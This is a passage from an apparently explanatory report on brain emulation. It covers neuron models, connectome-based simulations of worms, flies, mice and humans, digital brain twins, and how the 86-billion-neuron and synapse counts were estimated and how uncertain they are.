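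Multiplying any of these figures by 86 billion to get a parameter count for the brain would also be a mistake. The first and fourth rows of the table would give totals more than 1,000 times apart, and many of the parameters describe machinery that similar cells may share. Beniaguev and his colleagues point out that learning at synapses would mainly change the network's input layer, while the deeper layers stay fixed because they describe how that kind of cell works. They add that some learning takes place outside synapses. Spieler and colleagues caution that their parameters don't correspond to biological parts, and that the branched version works only if the modeller knows which synapses are neighbours.

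### What a fit to a model can't show

All of these networks imitate a simulated cell. The compartmental model is already a computer program, so matching it can't show whether living neurons do anything a computer can't. Any process missing from the model will be missing from the network too. The experiment shows how compactly a computer can reproduce what physiologists already know how to describe. Testing whether that description is right requires recordings from living neurons.

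Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues measured both kinds of error in three classes of human inhibitory neurons (*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, 2026). The classes, PVALB, SST and VIP, are named after proteins or peptides the cells make. For each class, they trained one network to imitate hundreds of compartmental models. They then compared the network with the models, and the models with recordings from the original cells.

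| Cell class | Voltage error, network against model | Voltage error, model against recording | Spike-count error, network against model | Spike-count error, model against recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVALB | 1.7% | 13.0% | 19% | 43% |
| SST | 1.9% | 15.4% | 12% | 35% |
| VIP | 2.7% | 24.5% | 18% | 50% |

The networks follow the models' voltages closely, but the models differ from the living cells about eight or nine times as much as the networks differ from the models. The group concludes that better compartmental models, or training directly on rich enough recordings, may matter as much as better networks. These cells received steady current from an electrode instead of spikes at thousands of synapses, so the percentages don't apply to the layer 5 cell. They still show why a network's near-perfect match to a model is weak evidence that it matches a living neuron.

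Part of the mismatch comes from the cell's own variability. A neuron can respond differently to repeats of the same current, and Ghafourpour and colleagues had only one or two recordings of each cell to compare with. For PVALB cells, a network failed to fire when its model did in 1.9% of cases, whereas repeated trials on the living cells disagreed in this way 20% of the time. Near the threshold, a model that always gives the same answer will be wrong on some trials. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) instead trains a network to generate a range of possible responses, so that the same current sometimes produces spikes and sometimes doesn't. Deutsch's definition of simulation requires this for random systems.

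Ordinary computation therefore reproduces the behavior of single cells reasonably closely, especially the shape of their spikes and how their firing rate rises with current. The remaining errors are too large to call the problem solved, but wrong conductances and natural variability could plausibly explain them, and nothing in them suggests a process that equations can't describe.

Once trained, the network for the layer 5 cell also ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model. The largest speedup Ghafourpour and colleagues report is 3,640 times. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses a similar method for simulating large circuits with detailed cells.

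### Human dendrites and "exclusive or"

Hay's model describes a rat cell, and human cells may do more. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual kind of calcium spike in the dendrites of human pyramidal cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. The spike is largest when the input just reaches threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues explain that this lets a dendrite respond when either of two groups of synapses is active alone but not when both are active together, a function called "exclusive or" (XOR).

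A standard unit with inputs X and Y, weights w₁ and w₂, and bias b responds when w₁X + w₂Y + b is greater than zero. No single unit of this kind can compute XOR.

| X | Y | Required response | What this demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. But the last row requires w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or less, so no choice of weights satisfies all four rows.

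Three units can compute exclusive or (XOR), which means responding when exactly one of two inputs is active. The first unit responds if at least one input is active, the second responds only if both are, and the third responds if the first is on and the second is off. The human dendrite can do this without such a network because its response falls when both inputs are active and the total input doubles.

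This is good evidence that a neuron is not a standard unit, but it does not prevent simulation, because a programmer can give an artificial unit a response that rises and then falls, and that unit can compute XOR alone. The finding also does not show that the whole cell outputs XOR. According to Shapira and colleagues, the cell body fires when one or more of its dendritic inputs reach threshold, which is ordinary "or", while other dendrites work more like "and".

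Human cells also seem more complex in other ways. Models suggest that a human pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 can support about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once in different parts of its dendrites, compared with 14 in the rat. Artificial networks trained to imitate models of the two cells were less accurate for the human cell at every network depth tested.

However, a brain may not use everything its cells can do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a model of the mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, about 50,000 of them detailed and the rest point neurons. A second version made only of point neurons gave results consistent with the first. Dendritic detail apparently made little difference to what the modellers measured, though it might matter more for learning or unusual inputs.

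### What a synapse's size reveals

Synapses differ greatly in strength. Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90% of the excitatory synapses on a neuron have an almost negligible effect at the cell body, so a cell with 10,000 inputs may respond mainly to 1,000 of them. A list of connections that treated every synapse as equal would badly misrepresent such a cell.

Theorists disagree about how finely a synapse can set its strength. In a model by Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel, the concentration of calcium determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, and the synapse then settles into one of two states, so it stores one bit. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined electron microscope images of the rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They found pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had received the same spikes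 and shared the same dendrite's activity, so any difference in their sizes indicated how imprecisely the cell sets size. Synapses within a pair were close in size, while sizes across the tissue varied widely, so synapses can have many more than two distinguishable sizes.

If there are n such sizes, a synapse can hold at most log₂ n bits. Sixteen sizes would give 4 bits and 32 would give 5, so miscounting the sizes by a factor of two changes the result by only one bit. A synapse reaches this maximum only if all sizes are equally common.

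Larger synapses tend to be stronger, but a synapse's effect also depends on its receptors, its distance from the cell body and the activity of neighbouring synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy reveals little about receptor types or ion channels. A synapse's size is therefore only partly comparable to a model's weight, which fully determines a connection's effect.

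### Signals that the wiring diagram misses

A map of the brain's connections can easily miss electrical synapses, or gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the other without a chemical messenger. The gap is only 2 to 4 nanometres wide, compared with 20 to 40 at a chemical synapse. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculates that a scan needs a resolution of 10 nanometres to capture chemical synapses but 1 nanometre to capture electrical ones. A scan at 10 nanometres could show two cells touching without showing that current passes between them. A scan at 1 nanometre produces 1,000 times as many data points, because the resolution is ten times finer in each of three dimensions.

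Neuromodulators can spread through the tissue, so they can reach neurons without a direct connection. In the crab's stomach circuit, the same neurons with the same wiring produce different rhythms depending on which neuromodulators are present.

Glial cells, which earlier researchers often regarded as only support for neurons, can also affect behaviour. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues placed young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. Glial cells became more active as the failed attempts added up, and the fish eventually gave up. When the researchers disabled these cells, the fish gave up less readily. A simulation with only neurons would need another way to keep track of the failed attempts.

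The most direct test of a wiring diagram comes from the worm *C. elegans*, whose connectome has been available for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while they recorded the responses of the others. Signals spread differently from what models based on the anatomy predicted. Some neurons influenced others they had no direct connection to, in some cases within a second. Many of these responses were missing in mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides, which are small protein-like messengers that can act at a distance. Part of the difference therefore came from signals that travel outside the synapses.

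The group also found that their measured map of influences predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. This fits the idea that worm simulations have lacked measurements more than computing power. A program can include the missing influences once someone has measured them, as this group did for many pairs of neurons in the head. Nobody yet knows how many such influences a larger brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues list the importance of gap junctions, glial cells and neuromodulators among the field's unresolved questions.

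## Simulations of whole nervous systems and what they reproduce

Biologists have had a wiring diagram for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer hardware can run a model of its 302 neurons. But nobody has fully emulated the animal. Modellers have simulated far larger nervous systems, the largest of which has as many neurons as a human brain. In general, the larger the simulation, the less of it comes from measurements of a real animal.

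### The worm

John White and his colleagues, who made the 1986 map, found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. The work took 15 years, because they had to trace the cells by hand on printed electron microscope images. The images came from five animals, including a larva and a male, so the map doesn't describe any one worm. Biologists have since mapped the brains of about ten individuals. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, although mostly the same cells touch in both.

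A modeller also has to find out how each cell responds to its input. Researchers think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes. The rest signal through voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so the model must include how strongly each connection acts at each voltage. To measure those voltages with an electrode, a researcher has to cut the worm open, hold it still and record from one or a few cells at a time. Microscopes can follow many more cells in a moving worm by tracking calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. In 2023 Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 head neurons at once this way, in about 60 worms, but they took only 1.7 readings a second and each session lasted 16 minutes.

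The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes them.

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, tried to simulate a whole worm, starting from its ion channels. Few of the channels had been recorded with electrodes, so the project estimated the others from related channels in different species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't sense its own movement because signals pass only from the neurons to the body. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning are still goals.

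BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the body and surroundings affect the neurons too. It has 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The group checked five neurons against electrode recordings and chose parameters for the others based on their function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, and connected the network to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzagged towards a chemical source, much as real worms do.

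The model's activity matches the worm's only approximately. The modellers compared how strongly pairs of neurons rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and report a mean squared error of 0.076. The correlation for a typical pair is therefore off by about 0.28, the square root of that figure. They had also tuned the synapses to reproduce this kind of data, so, as with the crab's stomach rhythm, the match doesn't show that they found the animal's own values. Deleting all the synapses or all the gap junctions in the model impaired its forward movement. A stricter test would be to delete the same connection in the model and in a living worm and compare the results.

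Simeon and colleagues (2024) skipped the biology and trained ordinary artificial networks to predict calcium recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict roughly the next 20 readings, or about 15 seconds. In the type that improved most steadily, doubling the training data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. The group estimated that predicting 180 readings, or about two minutes, would take some 30 times as much data, from about 8,400 worms. This is what one would expect if a prediction nine times as long requires an error nine times smaller, because

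1.57^4.9 ≈ 9 and 2^4.9 ≈ 30

Even with that much data, the result would be a simulation and not an emulation.

The 1986 map didn't lead to an emulation because it came long before the tools to measure what it leaves out. Researchers couldn't switch on individual worm neurons with light until 2005, and they couldn't record many neurons at once in a moving worm until later. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating the worm's neurons systematically to work out how each one turns inputs into outputs. This is possible, though they expect it to take thousands of hours of experiments.

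### The fruit fly

A fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as a worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the whole fly brain with more than 125,000 point neurons and 50 million synapses. They took the wiring from a connectome and set each neuron to excite or inhibit others based on the neurotransmitter it was predicted to release.

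They had to assume nearly everything else. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. The strength of a connection was simply

w = ± c × (number of synapses)

with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition. The constant c was the same throughout the brain, and the modellers set it by trial and error. Suppose that one cell makes 40 excitatory synapses on a neuron and another makes 15 inhibitory ones. If both fire together, they push the neuron's voltage up by 25c. The model ignores the differences in strength between living synapses.

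The model built by Shiu and colleagues still made several correct predictions. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the model's feeding region to see which would make the motor neurons fire, then used light to activate neurons in living flies and watched how the flies behaved. The model also correctly predicted how different tastes interact and identified a small group of neurons that control how a fly grooms its antennae.

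Press reports have credited the model with 95% accuracy. That figure can only be the share of tested predictions that came true, not a measure of how closely the model behaves like a fly, because the tests covered a limited set of predictions about feeding and grooming. The score also depends on how many easy cases the tests include. If 90 of 100 neurons have no effect on feeding, a model that always predicts "no effect" is right 90% of the time.

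It's surprising that such a crude model works at all. Mineault notes that different flies have very similar brains and that wiring determines much of a fly's behavior, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. Feeding and grooming also suit the method because they largely depend on which sensory neurons lead to which motor neurons. Reproducing a memory stored in the strengths of a few synapses would be a much harder test.

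Some modellers use training to fill in the missing values. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2024 simulation of the fly's optic lobe that accurately predicted which neurons respond to different visual stimuli. The modellers kept the measured wiring and trained the unknown properties of the cells and synapses until the network could detect motion. The result is good evidence that wiring reveals something about function, although neuroscientists still disagree about how much.

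### Virtual flies with bodies

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published the code for the brain, which is based on Shiu's model, but had not released the new part, the link between the brain and the body.

That link matters because it could produce most of the fly's behavior. If a neuron's activity is taken to mean "walk" and a ready-made program then moves six legs in the right order, the fly would walk convincingly even though its simulated brain had done nothing to coordinate the legs. Critics said that Eon's fly relied on a movement program of this kind. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blogger describes spending about three days reproducing at least part of the system and complains that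 nobody could verify Eon's result without the code.

Eon's model also lacked the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. A newer connectome of a male fly, from a project led by the Janelia research campus, includes the cord and has about 166,700 neurons in total. Modellers can use it to follow real wiring from the brain towards the muscles.

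In September 2026, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing Beat Saber and Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault looked at how they worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on one music track, failed on others, and made little use of what the fly "saw". Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the fly's connectome or trained the connectome's own weights. In both cases, the skill may come from the training and owe little to the fly. One could test this by randomly shuffling the connections and retraining. If the shuffled version played just as well, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing.

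Mineault considers a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome to be an unsolved research problem. He still likes the demonstrations as a way to interest the public in real data.

### Fish and mice

The larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so researchers can record activity across most of its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a model based on the fish's wiring accurately predicted activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. Models with a simulated body have also reproduced how the fish swims to keep up with moving surroundings. Researchers have imaged several whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, but they are still correcting their tracings of the cells.

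The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which software detected. People have so far corrected only a small fraction of the neurons.

In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated an entire mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They modelled each neuron as many compartments, which is much more detailed than treating it as a single point. Nobody has mapped the wiring of the whole mouse cortex, so they used data on cell types and on how regions connect, and software filled in the individual synapses. The model has about 2,600 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 4,400 in the cubic millimetre that researchers have measured. The project showed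 that a computer could run a model this large and detailed, but not that the model sees, learns or moves as a mouse does.

Eric Wang and his colleagues instead began with recordings. The Transmitter reports that they trained an AI model on the activity of about 135,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and that it can predict responses to new images and generalise to new mice. This kind of model is often called a digital twin. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), the twin of one mouse also predicted the locations and types of thousands of its neurons and the connections between them, and researchers confirmed the predictions with electron microscope images of that mouse's cortex. So the model learned something about the tissue rather than only memorising responses. But it covers only vision, and predicting responses well doesn't make it an emulation.

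Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, by 2028. Mapping the brain's wiring alone will probably take longer. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. The essay estimates that new methods could reduce the total to about five years and $100 million. These include swelling the tissue so that ordinary light can reveal synapses, marking each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and using software to correct the tracing. Even on this optimistic estimate, a team that began in March 2026 would finish in 2031.

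Hardware is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, which a single top graphics processor can perform. But the model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and such a processor has 0.288 terabytes, so at least four to seven processors would have to share the model and constantly exchange signals.

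### A human number of neurons

Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation, the Digital Brain, with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. They modelled each cell as a point neuron and used MRI scans of a person's brain to set how many neurons each region had and how strongly the regions connected. After they adjusted the parameters, the simulation's activity correlated closely with blood-flow signals in scans of a resting brain. They also gave the simulation a visual task.

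The simulation by Lu and colleagues is an impressive feat of computing, but MRI can't show synapses, so nobody had measured the connections between its individual neurons. The model averages about 560 synapses per neuron, far fewer than the mouse cortex has. Lu and colleagues also adjusted the model using the same kind of signals as those in the scans, so comparing it with the scans was not a fully independent test.

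| Simulation | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What the modellers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (BAAIWorm) | 136 | Connectome, with fitted strengths | Correlated activity and movement towards a chemical |
| Fly (Shiu and colleagues) | Over 125,000 | Connectome, with one constant for strength | Feeding and grooming predictions, some in living flies |
| Mouse cortex (Fugaku) | Nearly 10 million | Generated from data on cell types and regions | Mainly whether the computer could run it |
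| Human (Lu and colleagues) | Up to 86 billion | Generated from MRI scans | Match with blood-flow signals and a visual task |

A model can have the right number of neurons and synapses and still behave wrongly. Suppose two neurons each have one synapse on the other. If both synapses are excitatory, a single spike can pass back and forth indefinitely, which lets the circuit hold a signal. If both are inhibitory, the more active neuron silences the other, so the circuit selects one of the two.

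The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the number of neurons. The worm's 302 neurons form 302 × 301 = 90,902 ordered pairs, and each pair either has a connection or doesn't. That allows 2^90,902 wiring diagrams, a number with more than 27,000 digits, even ignoring how strong each connection is and whether it excites. A modeller who knows only the number of neurons therefore knows almost nothing about which diagram is right. Shuffling all the connections in Shiu's fly would leave it with the same number of neurons and synapses, but it would probably no longer respond to sugar by trying to eat.

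Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* recounts how the neuroscientist Henry Markram set out in 2005 to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. His plan grew into the Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro programme that began in 2013. Within about a year, nearly 800 neuroscientists had signed an open letter questioning its science, and a mediation committee later called for the project to be overhauled.

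### Where the measurements run out

Zanichelli and colleagues say that emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model in a body and an environment. They rated existing simulations on ten aspects, and none scored highly on all of them.

Mapping has become much cheaper, falling from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, according to the report. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion and a human's $8.6 trillion, so the price has to fall much further before whole brains like these are practical to map. The largest volume of human brain mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. It contains some 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for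 the AI transition?* estimates that imaging an entire human brain with current electron microscopes would take one machine 190,000 years and cost around $100 billion. Many machines could share the work, and because the tissue is dead, the imaging doesn't have to be quick.

Recording activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single spikes. The best attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain or half of a worm's neurons, and most use calcium signals, which are too slow to show every spike. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, or just over 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see data as the main bottleneck. They especially value data on structure and activity from the same individual, which are exceptionally rare.

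In a review, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to living people. They think a digital twin should represent one particular person and change with new measurements of that person, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. By this standard, Lu's simulation would need regular new scans to remain a twin. Zhang's group proposes judging an emulation by how much biological data constrains it rather than by its number of neurons. Electron microscopy generally requires dead, preserved tissue, so it can't follow a living brain. The group expects researchers to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about cell types and wiring over larger areas, and MRI scans of the individual. The twin would then have the person's large-scale anatomy, but most of its synapses would be typical human ones.

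Personalised models exist at a much coarser scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people's brains. Each model has 90 regions, and each region contains one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons. Researchers fitted each model to the corresponding person's MRI signals. In a comparison of 2,018 people, individual models fitted the observed activity 12% better on average than group models. The researchers then checked the models against grey matter volume, which they hadn't used in the fitting. Its average correlation with the models' excitability was 0.266, so excitability accounted for only about 7% of the variation in volume. The models capture something real about each person, but they don't simulate individual neurons, and the researchers don't present them as copies of anyone's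 thoughts or memories.

### Stanford's digital brain

In November 2026 Stanford University launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to scan roughly 100 people for about 14,000 hours in total (140 hours each) over five years and train an AI model on the results. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. When the project began, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

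The team will use two kinds of scanner because neither is good enough alone. Powerful MRI machines can locate activity to within about a millimetre, but they follow blood flow, which changes slowly. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons millisecond by millisecond but has trouble locating those neurons. In Chan (2026), *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, Daniel Yamins, one of the project's leaders, says the practical aim is to learn where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one.

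Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, rivalling recordings from inside the brain. The two scanners complement each other, so some gain is likely. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and an MRI scan reduces their activity to one number at a time. If half of them fire and the other half stay silent, swapping the halves could leave that number unchanged. The magnetic signal and the person's behaviour would rule out some of the possible firing patterns, but probably not most. Zanichelli and colleagues don't consider scans from outside the head detailed enough for emulation. The team could test its proposal by comparing the model's predictions with electrode recordings from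 surgical patients.

The Transmitter says that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility, and its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes neuroscientists as divided over whether such models will help them understand how brains work. Before Stanford's launch, Thomas Serre of Brown University explained the general worry in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026), saying that a model can predict brain responses very accurately without using the brain's mechanisms.

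Researchers at York University in Canada found evidence for this worry, according to WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026). They showed 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images to AI models and compared the models' internal features with recorded brain activity. The models' features generally predicted the neurons' responses well, but the neurons' responses were much worse predictors of many of the models' features. This can happen if a model has some features that match the brain's and many others that don't. A test that only measures how well the model predicts the brain will miss the extra features.

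These criticisms matter most if someone presents a predictive model as an emulation. A model that correctly predicts which treatment will help a patient is useful even if it works nothing like a brain. But a treatment changes the brain, so the model has to predict what happens under conditions unlike those in its training data, and a wrong mechanism is most likely to cause errors under such new conditions.

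### Missing data and possible ceilings

Missing data can explain most of these failures. Worm models lack synaptic strengths and neuropeptides. The fly model uses one constant for 50 million synapses, and the mouse and human simulations use invented connections because nobody has mapped the real ones. Researchers in these cases never put complete measurements into a model and found that it still failed, which would suggest a limit in principle on simulating brains.

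The closest thing to a hard limit on simulating a mammal's brain is the difficulty of recording every neuron while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues describe severe physical constraints on such recording and say there may be a maximum number of neurons anyone can record at once. Researchers could get around this limit by learning in worms, fish and flies how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to a preserved mammalian brain. They can't do this reliably yet, and it would work only if the preserved structure contains the necessary information.

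Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in a study published in 2025. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of synapses. The respondents didn't agree on which physical features are critical or how fine a scale matters. The median estimate was about 40% both for the probability that someone could extract memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure and for the probability that a preserved brain could in theory provide enough information for a successful emulation. Views on extracting memories didn't differ significantly by field or level of expertise.

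The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. These dates are opinions about a technology that nobody has demonstrated, so they shouldn't carry much weight. But they suggest that many neuroscientists think emulating the worm is possible and will take another 20 years or so.

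## Counting neurons, synapses and parameters

The simulation by Lu and colleagues had up to 86 billion neurons, the usual figure for the human brain. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) obtained that figure from the brains of four men. People who compare AI models with brains use this neuron count, a much rougher synapse count, and the models' parameter counts, which some developers keep secret.

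### How to count a brain's cells

The traditional way to count cells is to look at thin slices of tissue under a microscope, measure how densely the cells are packed, and multiply by the volume. This is difficult for a whole brain because the density varies so much from place to place. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, published a method that avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a liquid in which the cells' nuclei float freely. Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* explains that each brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.

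Azevedo's group used this method on the brains of men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had shown no sign of dementia:

1. They preserved each brain and cut it into the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum (the tightly folded structure at the back, beneath the cortex) and the rest. They left out the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem, because the autopsies had not cut every brain at the same level.
2. They ground up each part in a detergent solution, which breaks the cells open but leaves the nuclei whole.
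3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow and shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread.
4. They counted the nuclei in a tiny chamber of known volume and scaled the result up to the whole liquid.
5. They added an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of glial cells. They then checked at least 500 nuclei to see what fraction had the label.

Suppose that a cerebellum yields 1,000 millilitres of liquid with 85 million nuclei in each millilitre, or 85 billion cells in total. If 406 of 500 sampled nuclei have the neuron label, 81.2% of the cells are neurons, or about 69 billion. A sample of 500 is enough to keep the typical chance error in the percentage to about 1.7 points, or 1.5 billion neurons. Analysing one brain this way took four to six weeks.

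| Part of the brain | Share of mass | Neurons (billions) | Other cells (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 60.8 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 16.0 |
| The rest | 8% | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| Total | 100% | 86.1 | 84.6 |

Four in five of the brain's neurons are therefore in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Someone who uses 86 billion as a measure of thinking power is mostly counting cells in a region that few people associate first with thinking. The antibody misses some kinds of neuron, such as the cerebellum's large Purkinje cells, but Azevedo and colleagues consider them too few to affect the totals.

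Before 2009, textbooks usually said the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) found no direct count behind these figures. In an informal survey that Herculano-Houzel and Lent ran in 2007, most senior neuroscientists believed the numbers were established, but none could name a source. The neuron figure turned out to be roughly right, but the glial figure was about ten times too high. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) reports that evidence from tissue slices had always supported about one glial cell per neuron.

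### How certain the 86 billion is

The mathematician Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that four brains can't support such a precise figure. The 2009 paper gives the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest count and the highest, which is enough to work out the two counts in between. The four men had 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion neurons. For a sample of four, the 95% confidence interval for the average man is

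86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

or about 73 to 99 billion. The factor 3.182 is large because four measurements say little about how much people vary.

Goriely found only one other study of whole human brains that used this method. In it, Lent's group counted 62 to 72 billion neurons in the brains of five women aged 71 to 84, with an average of 67.3 billion. The confidence interval for that average is about 61 to 73 billion, so the two studies hardly agree. The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average to the men's brain mass would raise it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, a heavier brain didn't mean more neurons. Goriely also considers sex, age and undetected procedural errors, such as differences in how the groups dissected the brains, but can't tell from the data which of these explains the lower count.

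His range of 61 to 99 billion runs from the lower limit for women's average to the upper limit for men's. Individuals can vary more. If men's counts follow a bell curve, data from the same four brains would be consistent with a fifth man having anywhere from 57 to 115 billion neurons.

Lent (2025) defends the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He answers criticism of the sample size by stressing how hard it is to study human brains after death, and how much a count depends on a marker that labels only neurons. These difficulties explain why the sample has only four brains, but they don't make it more informative. Lent also recommends using such estimates cautiously, so he and Goriely disagree less than their titles suggest. "Around 86 billion" is a reasonable description of the 2009 result if "around" allows for an error of 10 or 20 billion.

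The number of neurons in the cortex is uncertain too. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) lists two large studies of tissue slices, which found averages of 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and a 2023 study that used the dissolving method on 43 brains and found an average of 10.2 billion. Individuals in the 2023 study ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, so even the highest count was below the four men's average of 16.3 billion. If 10.2 billion is right and the 2009 figures hold for the other parts of the brain, the whole brain has about 80 billion neurons.

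None of this changes the comparison with AI models much. The largest figure in Goriely's range is only 1.6 times the smallest, while the figures for synapses differ by a factor of ten.

### Estimating the number of synapses

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in two ways. One is to count synapses in small samples under an electron microscope and multiply their density by the volume of tissue. In Azevedo's brains, the grey matter of the cortex, which contains its cell bodies and most of its synapses, made up 42% of the total mass. That is about 630 grams, or roughly 600,000 cubic millimetres. If each cubic millimetre held 250 million synapses, the cortex would have

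600,000 × 250,000,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁴

synapses, which is the same as a published estimate for the human neocortex that Nowinski cites.

The other way is to multiply the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. Nowinski found figures for that average from 1,000 to 30,000. With 86 billion neurons, an average of 1,000 gives 8.6 × 10¹³ synapses and 10,000 gives 8.6 × 10¹⁴, roughly the usually quoted range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Nowinski halves the product because each synapse joins two neurons. This is correct if the average counts both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes on others, but not if it counts only the ones it receives.

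A bigger problem with the multiplication is that most neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only about five inputs each. Together, these 69 billion cells would receive about 0.35 trillion synapses. The cerebellum also has some 15 million Purkinje cells, which would add only 1.5 trillion even at 100,000 inputs each. An average of 10,000 synapses per neuron would give the cerebellum 690 trillion, several hundred times too many.

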